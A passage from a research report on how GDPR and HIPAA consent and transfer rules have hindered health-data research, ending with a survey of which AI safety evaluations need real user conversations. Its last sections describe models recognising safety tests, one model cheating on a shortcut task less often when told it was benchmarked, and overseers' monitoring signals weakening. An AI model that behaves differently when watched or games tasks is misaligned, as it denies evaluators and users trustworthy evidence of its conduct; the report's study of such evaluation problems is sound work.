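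The study may have lost some participants because of the regulations. Of the people who replied, 110 seemed willing to take part but returned incomplete forms, most often leaving blank the line saying they would not make money from any new test or treatment. The team did not know whether a rule that demanded explicit consent allowed it to fill in missing answers by telephone, so it left these people out, which seemed legally safer. With all 110, the study would have reached 26% of its target instead of 20%. Most of the shortfall arose because people were hard to find years after their treatment, and any consent requirement would have led to that loss.

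The comments that Mee and colleagues collected from Irish researchers suggest a larger effect. A data protection officer, who advises an institution on privacy law, said research using old patient files had stopped completely for more than a year. The patients had never consented to research, and the government was slow to amend the rules. A professor of critical care said the regulations had stopped his group's work for almost a year. Mee and colleagues invited these comments by email, so they do not show how common such stoppages were. The Irish Research Nurses Network said the GDPR itself had not harmed research and blamed the national regulations.

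American researchers have measured more carefully how much consent requirements hinder research. The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) took effect in April 2003. It usually requires a patient's written authorisation before researchers can use identifiable medical records, although a review board can waive this requirement.

*Potential impact of the HIPAA privacy rule on data collection* (Armstrong et al., 2005) compared two groups of heart patients at the University of Michigan. Before the rule, staff phoned patients after six months and asked for spoken consent to an interview, and 96.4% of 1,221 patients agreed. After the rule, staff first mailed a consent form, and only 34.0% of 967 patients gave permission. The drop of 62 percentage points therefore combines the effects of the rule and of switching from a phone call to a letter.

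*Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on the rule, describes a better-controlled test. Beebe and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic randomly divided 6,939 people into two groups and required only one group to return a HIPAA authorisation form. Participation was 55% without the form and 39.8% with it. Requiring the one-page form reduced participation by about 15 points, roughly a quarter of the fall in Michigan.

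Requiring consent can also distort the results. The Michigan patients who consented were older, more often married and less likely to die within six months, so a registry that included only them would underestimate deaths. Beebe and colleagues found no such bias, perhaps because their form was short and simple. A study of volunteered chatbot conversations could similarly underestimate harm if the people harmed most were the least likely to volunteer.

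Some researchers restored recruitment by changing how they approached patients. In a study of American veterans, recruitment fell from 7 patients a week to 1.9 when the rule stopped research assistants from approaching patients directly. The team then had the clinic's desk staff introduce the study and placed an assistant where patients would easily see them. Recruitment rose to 7.1 a week, then slipped to 5.2. Other teams had to change their plans before they began. *Conducting Molecular Epidemiological Research in the Age of HIPAA* describes a breast cancer study in New York that planned to find patients through hospitals' pathology reports and contact them unless their doctors objected. HIPAA arrived while the researchers were setting up the study, and they could not use this method.

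### Coded data that counted as personal

Consent is particularly hard to get when researchers hold coded data. A biobank, which stores tissue samples and related information, may have no way to learn its donors' names. Under the reading of the GDPR that prevailed until 2025, its data were still personal, so it needed a legal basis for using them but could not ask the donors for consent.

Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether this was new. *Towards trust-based governance of health data research* (Bak, Ploem and colleagues, 2023) says that the GDPR only clarified what the EU's 1995 data protection directive already required. Peloquin and colleagues point out that under the same directive, the British data protection authority had accepted that coded data could be anonymous when held by a researcher who didn't have the key. In 2016 the Court of Justice had also suggested that data might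 not be personal for someone legally barred from identifying the people in it. Both accounts can be true, because the written rule may have changed little while many research institutions began to apply it for the first time.

In spring 2020, at the health ministry's request, Austria's public health institute set up a COVID-19 data platform within weeks to give researchers information on infections and hospital stays. Vukovic, Ivankovic and colleagues (2022) report in *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe* that the institute had planned to share pseudonymised records, but national data protection rules did not allow this, so it shared only anonymous data.

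Anonymous data are often less useful. A researcher who wants to know whether an infected patient returned to hospital six months later must be able to link two records of the same person. In an American test described in the National Academies chapter, Clause and colleagues took the records of about 4,700 hospital discharges and removed everything that HIPAA's standard for de-identified data required. This left 31% fewer distinct pieces of data than removing only the direct identifiers. The missing information included the time between episodes of care, which researchers particularly wanted.

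There is less evidence that classifying coded data as personal hindered sharing than there is for the failed transfers. Peloquin and colleagues write that many institutions became reluctant to share data or refused to, but they name none, and the Austrian restriction came from national rules. No study isolates the effect of the classification, which mattered mainly because it made the GDPR's other conditions apply to coded data.

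### Different answers in different places

A study that uses patients from several countries must satisfy each country's laws and often each hospital's ethics committee, which decides whether research on people may go ahead. Lalova-Spinks, De Sutter and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges related to data protection in clinical research*, surveyed 191 people in the EU and the United Kingdom between April and December 2021: 100 doctors who ran studies, 46 members of ethics committees and 45 data protection officers or lawyers. The lack of harmonised rules was the biggest challenge they found, and 11 of the 14 people who also gave interviews raised it.

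One disagreement is about whether consent should be the legal basis for clinical trials. The EDPB advises against it, because patients may not feel free to refuse a doctor who is running the study. Peloquin and colleagues find this odd, since the same patient can validly agree to take an untested drug. Many ethics committees insist on consent anyway. In the survey, 10 of the 16 data protection officers and lawyers who answered the question, and 22 of the 29 doctors, said that committees sometimes demanded a particular legal basis, typically consent. Interviewees said that national law requires consent in Austria, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland.

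Under the GDPR, the controller makes decisions about research data, and ethics committees have no specific role in them. In practice, a committee can withhold approval until the researchers agree with it. One interviewee had sometimes stopped a study because committees gave conflicting advice. A doctor said the committee at his hospital had rejected a study that another hospital in the same city approved.

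Lalova-Spinks and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and professional networks, and people with strong complaints may have been more willing to reply. Most respondents lived in Western Europe. Many dropped out or skipped questions, so some results rest on 16 answers out of a possible 191. The survey is reliable evidence that conflicting advice occurs in many countries, but it can't show what share of studies that advice delays.

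Bak and colleagues studied ESCAPE-NET, a European consortium that combines data on sudden cardiac arrest, including records of about 85,000 patients. They observed the project for three years and, between May and September 2018, interviewed 16 of its researchers from ten groups in six countries. In eight of the ten groups, researchers said the introduction of the GDPR hampered their work. Experts at the participating institutions interpreted the rules differently, and some groups had to stop studies for up to two years while they sorted out the legal questions. Some groups could not use data on people who had died, because the GDPR leaves such data to national law. Sudden cardiac arrest often kills within minutes, so excluding these people could bias the results.

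These interviews took place in the GDPR's first months, when confusion was probably at its worst. Bak, Ploem and their co-authors took part in the consortium's meetings and legal approvals themselves, so they knew in unusual detail why studies stopped, but they had no similar project without the GDPR to compare it with. They noticed that the burden seemed to lessen once institutions had standard templates and their lawyers knew the rules better.

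Institutions can apply the same privacy law differently. HIPAA, a federal rule, is the same throughout the United States and allows a hospital to rely on another institution's review of a study. Yet when researchers in Washington State asked 19 hospitals for access to medical records so they could check the accuracy of linked birth records, none accepted the researchers' existing approval, and all 19 required different forms or procedures. More uniform European legislation might therefore remove conflicts between national laws while hospitals' requirements continue to differ.

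### Refusing what the law allowed

Nine of those 19 hospitals insisted on a full review by their own boards, citing HIPAA's civil and criminal penalties as the main reason. Fear of punishment can stop sharing even where the law permits it. In *Data Sharing Under the General Data Protection Regulation*, an opinion article by medical researchers and legal scholars, Vlahou, Hallinan and colleagues (2021) say that European institutions frequently keep data and samples in-house. The GDPR does not require this, but Vlahou and colleagues think the institutions are often afraid of violating it.

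This kind of caution is hard to prove, because an outsider must know both that an institution refused and that it could lawfully have agreed. Both facts are clear in a few American cases. California law required hospitals to report cancer cases to a state registry, and HIPAA did not change that duty, but after HIPAA took effect, 17 hospitals in the San Francisco area restricted the registry's access to patient data. The restrictions nearly ended a study of why African Americans there had a higher risk of lung cancer. The dispute took two years to settle.

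After HIPAA, researchers asked 27 hospitals in Los Angeles County to join an observational study of children injured in car crashes. Six refused, although the study clearly qualified for a waiver of patients' authorisation. Before HIPAA, all 27 had approved a riskier and much more intrusive study, a randomised trial of emergency treatment for children who could not breathe properly, without requiring consent in advance. The researchers acknowledged that they could not prove HIPAA caused the refusals.

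A hospital's own policy can matter more than the text of the law. Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was recruiting pregnant women for a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Before HIPAA, her team recruited 12.4 women a week. In 2002, before the rule applied, the hospital stopped recruitment for four months while it decided how to comply. Recruitment resumed at 2.5 women a week when the hospital refused to waive the requirement for patients' authorisation, rose to 5.7 when it granted waivers, and fell to 3.3 when it withdrew them after a merger. The rule did not change over these three periods.

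Ness also ran the largest survey on HIPAA and research, in 2007. Of the 1,527 epidemiologists who replied, 68% rated the difficulty the rule had added to research at four or five out of five. The Associated Press' *Privacy rule takes its toll on research* reports that one in nine had abandoned an idea because they expected a refusal. A count of rejected applications would miss these projects because they never reach a review board.

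Nobody knows how representative these epidemiologists were. Ness's survey went to 10,347 email addresses through thirteen professional societies, but many epidemiologists belonged to more than one society, so the response rate could not be calculated. The analysis also included only those who had applied to a review board since the rule took effect. Respondents' answers about five imaginary studies are more informative than their general complaints. HIPAA allowed all five studies without patients' authorisation, in some cases with a waiver. Depending on the study, between 5% and 34% of respondents thought that their own board would reject it. These answers measure researchers' expectations, which may have been wrong, but a researcher who expects a refusal may give up without applying.

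There are similar but less detailed accounts from Europe. A researcher in ESCAPE-NET recalled the ethics committee and data protection officers saying that "your own fear and uncertainty" prevented the research, not the law. Some institutions may also have used privacy law as an excuse not to share data, which people interviewed by Vukovic and colleagues said sometimes happened. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an institution is afraid to share or doesn't want to, because in both cases it says that the GDPR prevents it from sharing.

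### Evidence that the GDPR helped

Some people in the same interviews viewed the GDPR more favourably. Between July 2019 and April 2020, Vukovic and colleagues spoke to 17 experts who had worked on sharing health data across European borders. About a third saw the GDPR as a barrier, a fifth as an enabler, another fifth as both, and about a third as neither. Those who praised it said that it made agreements between institutions more transparent, helped to keep patients' trust, and had encouraged methods of analysis that leave the data where they are. A fifth of this group is only three or four people, so the proportions would probably change in a larger one. But the interviews show that experienced people disagreed about the GDPR's overall effect.

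*Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* (Benfatto and Drago, 2021) reviews the decisions of an ethics committee in Catania, Sicily, on 822 research proposals from June 2014 to December 2018. The committee asked for changes to 374 of them, and privacy was a main reason in 52 of those cases, or 14%. After the GDPR took effect, only 4 of 70 proposals, or 6%, needed major privacy revisions. Benfatto and Drago credit the GDPR for replacing unclear rules with a common standard.

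They do not explain whether the 70 proposals are those the committee sent back for changes or all those it considered. The share with privacy problems fell from about 16% to 6% on the first reading, but only from 6.4% to 5.7% on the second. The first reading is more likely, because the committee sent back 119 proposals in 2018 and about 70 of these would fall in the last seven months of the year.

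Even so, four cases at one committee in seven months are weak evidence. The share of all proposals that the committee sent back rose from 51% in 2017 to 57% in 2018, so approval did not become easier overall. The committee also saw only submitted projects, so it would have found fewer privacy problems if the GDPR had led some researchers to drop difficult projects before submitting them.

A privacy law can achieve its purpose while making research harder. In an American survey of 89 investigators at research centres attached to health-care providers, 60% reported difficulty doing research under HIPAA and 59% said the rule had strengthened patients' privacy. Some of the delay researchers complain about is time spent on protections that patients may want.

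### What the law forbade and what it discouraged

These cases fall into different legal categories, although the researchers affected might describe all of them as projects that privacy law had stopped:

| Case | What the law said |
|---|---|
| Continuing transfers to the NIH | Forbidden without a safeguard that the NIH could accept |
| Coded records on the Austrian platform | Forbidden by national rules |
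| Irish research on old patient files without consent | Forbidden by national rules, unless a committee granted an exemption |
| Incomplete consent forms in the Irish breast cancer study | Unclear |
| ESCAPE-NET studies that paused for up to two years | Unclear until the institutions agreed on an interpretation |
| Crash study in Los Angeles | Allowed with a waiver |
| Reports to the Californian cancer registry | Required by state law |

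Where the law forbade sharing, even willing institutions needed a change in the law or a new international agreement. The clearest European prohibitions were narrow. One applied to recipients that could not sign a contract, and the others came from national rules on health data. None of them would automatically apply to an AI company that gives chats to a private evaluator.

Uncertainty and caution are more likely to spread to other fields, because the GDPR's fines and general principles apply to every kind of personal data. Guidance and standard templates can reduce both without new legislation. Half of the people Lalova-Spinks and colleagues interviewed wanted a harmonised interpretation of the GDPR, and most saw little value in amending it. However, the best evidence that caution stops lawful sharing comes from American hospitals, and no European study shows how often this happens under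 the GDPR.

After *Schrems II*, a university could still lawfully send data to many countries if it first made a proper assessment of their laws. For an institution that could not afford the lawyers, this condition could have the same effect as a ban. In Lalova-Spinks and colleagues' survey, 13 of the 19 ethics committee members who answered a question about how companies and universities coped with the GDPR had noticed differences between them. They said that companies were better prepared because they had better-qualified staff and more money for compliance. A large AI company would have the same advantage, but a small outside evaluator might not.

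## Have the obstacles to research lasted?

Some obstacles eased within about two years, as institutions worked out what the GDPR required of them. Others needed a court ruling, official guidance or new legislation. Some of these came five to eight years after the GDPR took effect, and the rest are still to come. The NIH's problem remains largely unsolved, because European institutes still have no standard way to send patient data regularly to an American public body.

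### A new agreement, mainly for companies

In July 2023, three years after the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, the European Commission adopted its replacement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. This adequacy decision covers only American organisations that sign up to its rules. A European company can send personal data to these organisations without using standard contractual clauses or doing its own study of American surveillance law.

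The framework did little for the researchers who had complained most. *BRIDGE pilot study* (Hou, Bisson and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covers only the private sector, so public bodies such as universities and government agencies, including the NIH, cannot join. Peloquin and colleagues criticised a similar gap in the Privacy Shield in 2020.

Universities that can sign the standard clauses benefited indirectly from the adequacy decision. To win the decision, the US government restricted its intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data and gave Europeans a new way to complain. These protections also apply to data sent under the clauses, so a sender no longer has to assess American law from scratch. This reduced the extra work *Schrems II* had created but did not affect sovereign immunity.

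The EU-US Data Privacy Framework may not last, since the Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, arguing that it allowed disproportionate data collection and lacked adequate safeguards (Armangau, 2025, *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US*). The EU's General Court rejected his challenge on 3 September 2025.

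Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, asking it to set aside the ruling and annul the Commission's decision, according to the official notice, EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). A law firm's commentary, WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), warned that the case could have major consequences for companies that rely on the framework. If Latombe wins, those companies will be in roughly the same position as in July 2020, when the Court struck down the previous framework.

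### Other routes for public bodies

In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) approved the first certification scheme for data transfers, Europrivacy. An organisation outside Europe that the GDPR does not cover can now have its handling of incoming data certified, which helps the European sender show that the data is properly safeguarded. This route did not exist in practice when Bentzen and colleagues reviewed the options in 2021. However, Article 46 of the GDPR also requires a certified recipient to make binding and enforceable commitments. A US federal agency may be unable to make these, just as it was unable to sign the standard clauses.

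European governments have been more accommodating to their own tax authorities. These authorities regularly and automatically exchange data with other countries, but Article 49's derogation for important public interests is meant for exceptional transfers. In June 2026, the member states' governments were preparing their position in the Council of the EU on a wider reform of the GDPR. Their draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would have added a recital confirming that the derogation covers regular tax exchanges, with appropriate safeguards. The Commission's original proposal had not changed the transfer rules. The tax recital suggests that governments can interpret those rules flexibly when their own work depends on it.

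### The European Health Data Space

The most ambitious remedy is the European Health Data Space, a regulation the EU adopted in early 2025. It creates a common system for the secondary use of health data, which means using the data for purposes such as research rather than for treating the patient.

A researcher will apply for a permit from a public authority called a health data access body. The authority will check the project against a list of allowed purposes, which includes health research and expressly mentions training, testing and evaluating algorithms. If it grants the permit, hospitals and other data holders must supply the data. The researcher will then analyse anonymised or pseudonymised records in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system from which they may export only non-personal results. Nobody has to ask patients for consent, but patients can opt out at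 any time without giving a reason. Member states may override the opt-out for some public-interest purposes.

This system could remove several obstacles. A hospital's fear of fines will matter less, because the hospital will no longer decide whether to share. Researchers will not have to trace thousands of former patients, the step at which the Irish breast cancer study lost most of its intended participants. The main rules will also be the same in every member state, although countries may add stricter conditions for genetic and a few other kinds of data.

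But Hou and colleagues give March 2029 as the starting date for secondary use through the shared infrastructure, so researchers will have to wait until almost eleven years after the GDPR took effect. Permits can also cause delays. Finland's national act on the secondary use of health data also relies on permits and secure environments, and that act, not the GDPR, measurably harmed research with the country's medical registries.

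Countries outside the EU can take part only from March 2035. Hou and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lalova-Spinks and others, name three conditions for American participation. The Commission must clarify which GDPR transfer mechanism applies, the US authorities must be willing to appoint a national contact point, and that contact point must offer a way around sovereign immunity. Sovereign immunity was already a problem for the NIH in 2019.

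### Thirty steps across the Atlantic

Hou and colleagues' own project, the BRIDGE pilot study, tried to make the existing rules easier to follow. It ran from 2023 to 2025 and grew out of an initiative that the German health ministry had launched with American partners. Clinicians, lawyers, policymakers and specialists in medical data wrote a 30-step procedure for exchanging health data between the EU and the United States. The steps are divided equally among preparing the project, handling the core data, and combining and analysing those data. The procedure emphasises early assessment of data protection risks, secure transfer and repeated checks.

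The team then asked other experts to put the steps in order. Of the 178 people who opened the survey, 56 completed it, more than half of them in Germany. Of these 56, 38 moved at least one step in the preparation phase, but the combined ranking kept the original order. The experts evidently disagreed about how to prepare a transfer, but not in any consistent direction. The team settled the final version in four online meetings, where attendance fell from 22 to 8.

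Hou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet used the procedure in a real exchange. It might have helped the ESCAPE-NET groups that stopped work while their experts argued about the rules, but not the NIH, because a checklist cannot supply a missing legal basis or let a federal agency sign a contract. Hou and colleagues knew of no earlier general guide of this kind, so when they published theirs in February 2026, hospital lawyers still had no tested general procedure for sending patient records to America.

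### Guidance after five years

In 2021 the EDPB announced guidelines on scientific research. It adopted a draft, Guidelines 1/2026, on 15 April 2026 and invited comments until 25 June. The details below come from this draft and may differ in the final version.

The draft would help medical researchers in three main ways:

- **Reuse of existing records.** The draft confirms the GDPR's presumption that research is compatible with the purpose for which a hospital collected its records, so a cautious hospital could point to the regulators' own reading.
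- **Broad consent.** Donors to a biobank cannot give specific consent to a study that nobody has designed yet. The draft would let them consent to an area of research, such as heart disease, if the researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the vague purpose. Researchers could also use "dynamic" consent, in which they ask again as each project takes shape, or combine the two.
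- **Longer storage.** Researchers could keep personal data after a study ends if its results lead to further projects that need them.

The EDPB also accepts that commercial research can be a legitimate interest and that genuine research often deserves significant weight against the interests of the people whose data is used.

The draft partly provides the harmonised interpretation that many of Lalova-Spinks and colleagues' interviewees wanted. However, it does not address the national laws that restricted Irish patient files and Austrian COVID-19 records, and it has no chapter on transfers abroad. Broad consent also does not help with old records whose subjects never agreed to any research. An ethics committee that insists on consent could still withhold approval, whatever the EDPB thinks of the legal basis.

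### What will count as research?

Researchers benefit from these relaxations only if their work is "scientific research", which the GDPR's articles do not define. The EDPB's draft guidelines list six factors that indicate whether work qualifies, but guidelines do not bind courts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

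The member states hesitated over the definition. An early Council of the EU text appeared to drop it, which EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed in March 2026 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council's presidency restored the definition in a stricter form at the request of several governments. The new wording drew partly on the EDPB's guidelines, according to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

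In the European Parliament, two members lead the work: Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat. Their joint draft report of June 2026 kept most of the Commission's definition. They have since proposed opposing ones, according to Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, an opinion piece that argues the case of a group representing researchers, universities and libraries. The main versions are:

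| Version | What would count as research |
|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Work that adds to knowledge or applies it in new ways, aims to benefit society and follows ethical standards; it may also serve a commercial interest |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Autonomous and independent work that adds to knowledge, uses a systematic method, follows ethical standards and produces verifiable, transparent results |
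| Salla | Work that fits the OECD's model definition of research and development |
| Kaljurand | Autonomous work in the public interest, with no mention of commercial aims |

Companies could still qualify under the Council's independence requirement. The recitals in its June draft state that private firms can carry out research and that others can use the results commercially. Kaljurand's version would make it harder for a company to qualify.

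Several amendments in Parliament address AI, which the Commission's definition of scientific research does not mention. Some would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. That exclusion might not cover an outside evaluator that only tests a finished product, but it might cover a company that runs the same tests to improve its next model.

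Some members of Parliament want to delete the definition, because it determines who gets lighter duties and a broad one could weaken data protection. Wyber accepts that the concern is legitimate but replies that, without a definition, regulators and courts would keep deciding case by case who qualifies, leaving researchers with the uncertainty they already face.

The June draft of the Omnibus would also lift a hospital's duty to tell patients before it reuses their data for research if telling them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. But the exemption covers only further use by the same controller, so it would help a hospital that studies its own records but might not help one that passes them to a university.

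None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to a German news report (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a final text. In March 2026, EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of the year.

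The wording may change again in those talks. On 27 November 2026 Science Europe welcomed the Council's progress but asked for the definition to clearly include exploratory research and attempts to reproduce earlier results.

### Were the problems only transitional?

The evidence that the obstacles were temporary comes mostly from what happened inside institutions. Bak and colleagues saw the burden in ESCAPE-NET lessen once institutions had templates and their lawyers knew the rules. The Finnish diabetes study resumed after 18 months. Kao and Kang found that drug companies ran slightly more trials with existing partners after 2018, which suggests that organisations could manage the GDPR once they had a working arrangement. Many of the worst accounts also date from the GDPR's first two years, when nobody had much experience with it.

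The economic evidence, however, suggests that the obstacles have lasted. Kao and Kang described the fall in trials as persistent, and the gap in research spending that Koski found was widest in the fourth year, though the pandemic and the new trials law may have contributed to that. American experience with HIPAA also suggests that time alone does not remove the obstacles. When Ness surveyed epidemiologists in 2007, HIPAA's privacy rule had applied for four years, and most still rated the difficulty it added at four or five out of five.

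Settling the question would require measurements of refusals and delays at the same institutions on several dates, and neither side has them. Lalova-Spinks and colleagues surveyed their respondents only once, in 2021. The figure of one NIH agreement in more than three years also dates from 2021, and the NIH may have reached others since.

The dates of the remedies are easier to establish:

| Obstacle | Remedy | Approximate years after May 2018 |
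|---|---|---|
| Conflicting advice within a project | Templates and experience | 2 |
| Transfers to American companies after *Schrems II* | Data Privacy Framework, July 2023 | 5 |
| Coded data treated as personal for every holder | Court of Justice judgment, September 2025 | 7 |
| Uncertainty about the research provisions | EDPB draft guidelines, April 2026 | 8 |
| No legal definition of research | Digital Omnibus, 2027 at the earliest | 9 or more |
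| Differing national rules on health data | European Health Data Space, from March 2029 | 11 |
| Regular transfers to American public bodies | No general remedy; the US could join the Health Data Space from March 2035 | 17 or more |

Problems that institutions could solve themselves seem to have been mostly temporary, but those that needed action from courts, regulators or legislators lasted much longer. Companies got a solution for their data transfers years before public researchers could expect one.

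Experience with the GDPR also does not pass automatically from one organisation to another, which fits the loss of new partnerships in Kao and Kang's data. Compliance may therefore have become easier for a hospital that had already shared data with a university, while two organisations that had never worked together still had to start with contracts and legal analysis.

Delays of this length would do more damage to AI evaluation than to most medical research. Data on cardiac arrests are still useful after a two-year pause, because the condition has hardly changed. AI companies often replace their models within months, so an evaluator that waited two years for chat logs would probably be studying a product no longer in use.

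## Which AI safety evaluations need data about real users?

A long wait for chat logs hinders only the safety evaluations that use them, and many do not. A safety evaluation is any test or investigation of whether an AI model or product behaves dangerously or harms its users. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, distinguishes three stages of oversight in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The later stages generally need more data about users:

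| Evaluation | Data about users it needs | What evaluators lose without real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) before release | Little or none | How often users would run into the problem |
| Tests of the finished product through its public interface | None; testers use their own accounts | How the product treats people who have used it for months |
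| Tests built from real conversations | Many chats, without names | Realistic situations, and good forecasts of how often a model will fail |
| Measurement of harms in use, such as encouragement of self-harm or delusion | Many chats, often about health, sometimes a series from one person | Nearly all evidence of how common the harm is |
| Searches for misuse | Chats linked to accounts | Nearly all evidence of what misusers actually do |
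| Investigation of a single incident | One identifiable person's chats | Usually the investigation itself |

### Testing what a model can do

Before a release, evaluators may test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. They write the prompts themselves, so they need access to the model and not to anyone's chats. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators:

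| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies | The basics, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data | More detail, such as how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in capabilities |
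| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and controlled searches of the training data | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Charnock and colleagues do not include users' chats at any level of access. The closest item is the search of training data at AL3, since that data may contain information about people. They see security, including leaks of trade secrets, and the demands on a company's staff as the two main difficulties with wider access. Outside evaluators can also be short of time. The Code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic,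 had a week at most, and looser privacy rules would not have given them longer.

Capability tests measure what a model can do under pressure, but not how many people will ask it for dangerous help or how often it will fail at ordinary requests.

### Testing the product people use

Evaluators often send their prompts through an API, which connects software directly to a model. Most people instead use a chatbot, where the company adds hidden instructions, filters and other features. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by sending identical prompts both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. The nine sets of test questions covered areas including general ability, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

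Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbots, and the API's answers were more consistent when the team repeated a question. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions and changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The comparison is inexact because companies do not reveal which version of a model the chatbot uses. Still, evaluators who want to know how a chatbot behaves should test the chatbot itself.

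Evaluators can test a chatbot product through their own accounts, without access to other people's data. Wang and colleagues used eleven accounts of their own. To keep the comparison fair, they switched off memory and personalisation where they could and opened a new chat for every question. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot answers someone who has confided in it every night for months. Earlier work they cite found that ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same prompts differently in real users' sessions than the bare model did, because the products adapt to the person. Testers can build up a long history on an invented account, but they have to guess what a real user's history looks like.

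### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of scripted tests is that models can often recognize them, which has made real conversations more valuable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They showed the GPT-5.2 model transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. Its clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

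There is some evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

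*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reported that Anthropic's automated reviewers concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

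*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every result is too favourable. The error may go either way, and only a comparison with real use will show which.

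Other signs that evaluators rely on are also becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a model's bad behaviour have weakened in the institute's pre-release tests. Some weakened faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

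Evaluators can make tests realistic without using real customers' data. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated coding work inside an AI company, and four models could not reliably tell the simulation from records of UK AISI's own staff at work. Staff records work well for testing coding agents because the evaluator's colleagues do the same kind of work as the real users. It would be much harder to recruit colleagues whose chatbot conversations resemble those of lonely or delusional people.

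### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues made tests from past conversations between users and an older model. They deleted the older model's last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. AI graders then checked the new replies for 20 categories of undesired behaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would produce them after release, then compared the forecast with real traffic.

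The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, corporate accounts, API traffic, coding sessions and chats with attached files. The people left out may differ from those included, as in medical studies that require consent. Software first removed account identifiers and identifying details from the conversations. OpenAI calls these conversations "de-identified", but some may still be personal data under the GDPR.

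The replayed chats almost completely solved the recognition problem, as GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests. Where a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that provoked bad replies in the past, did so in 7 of 13.

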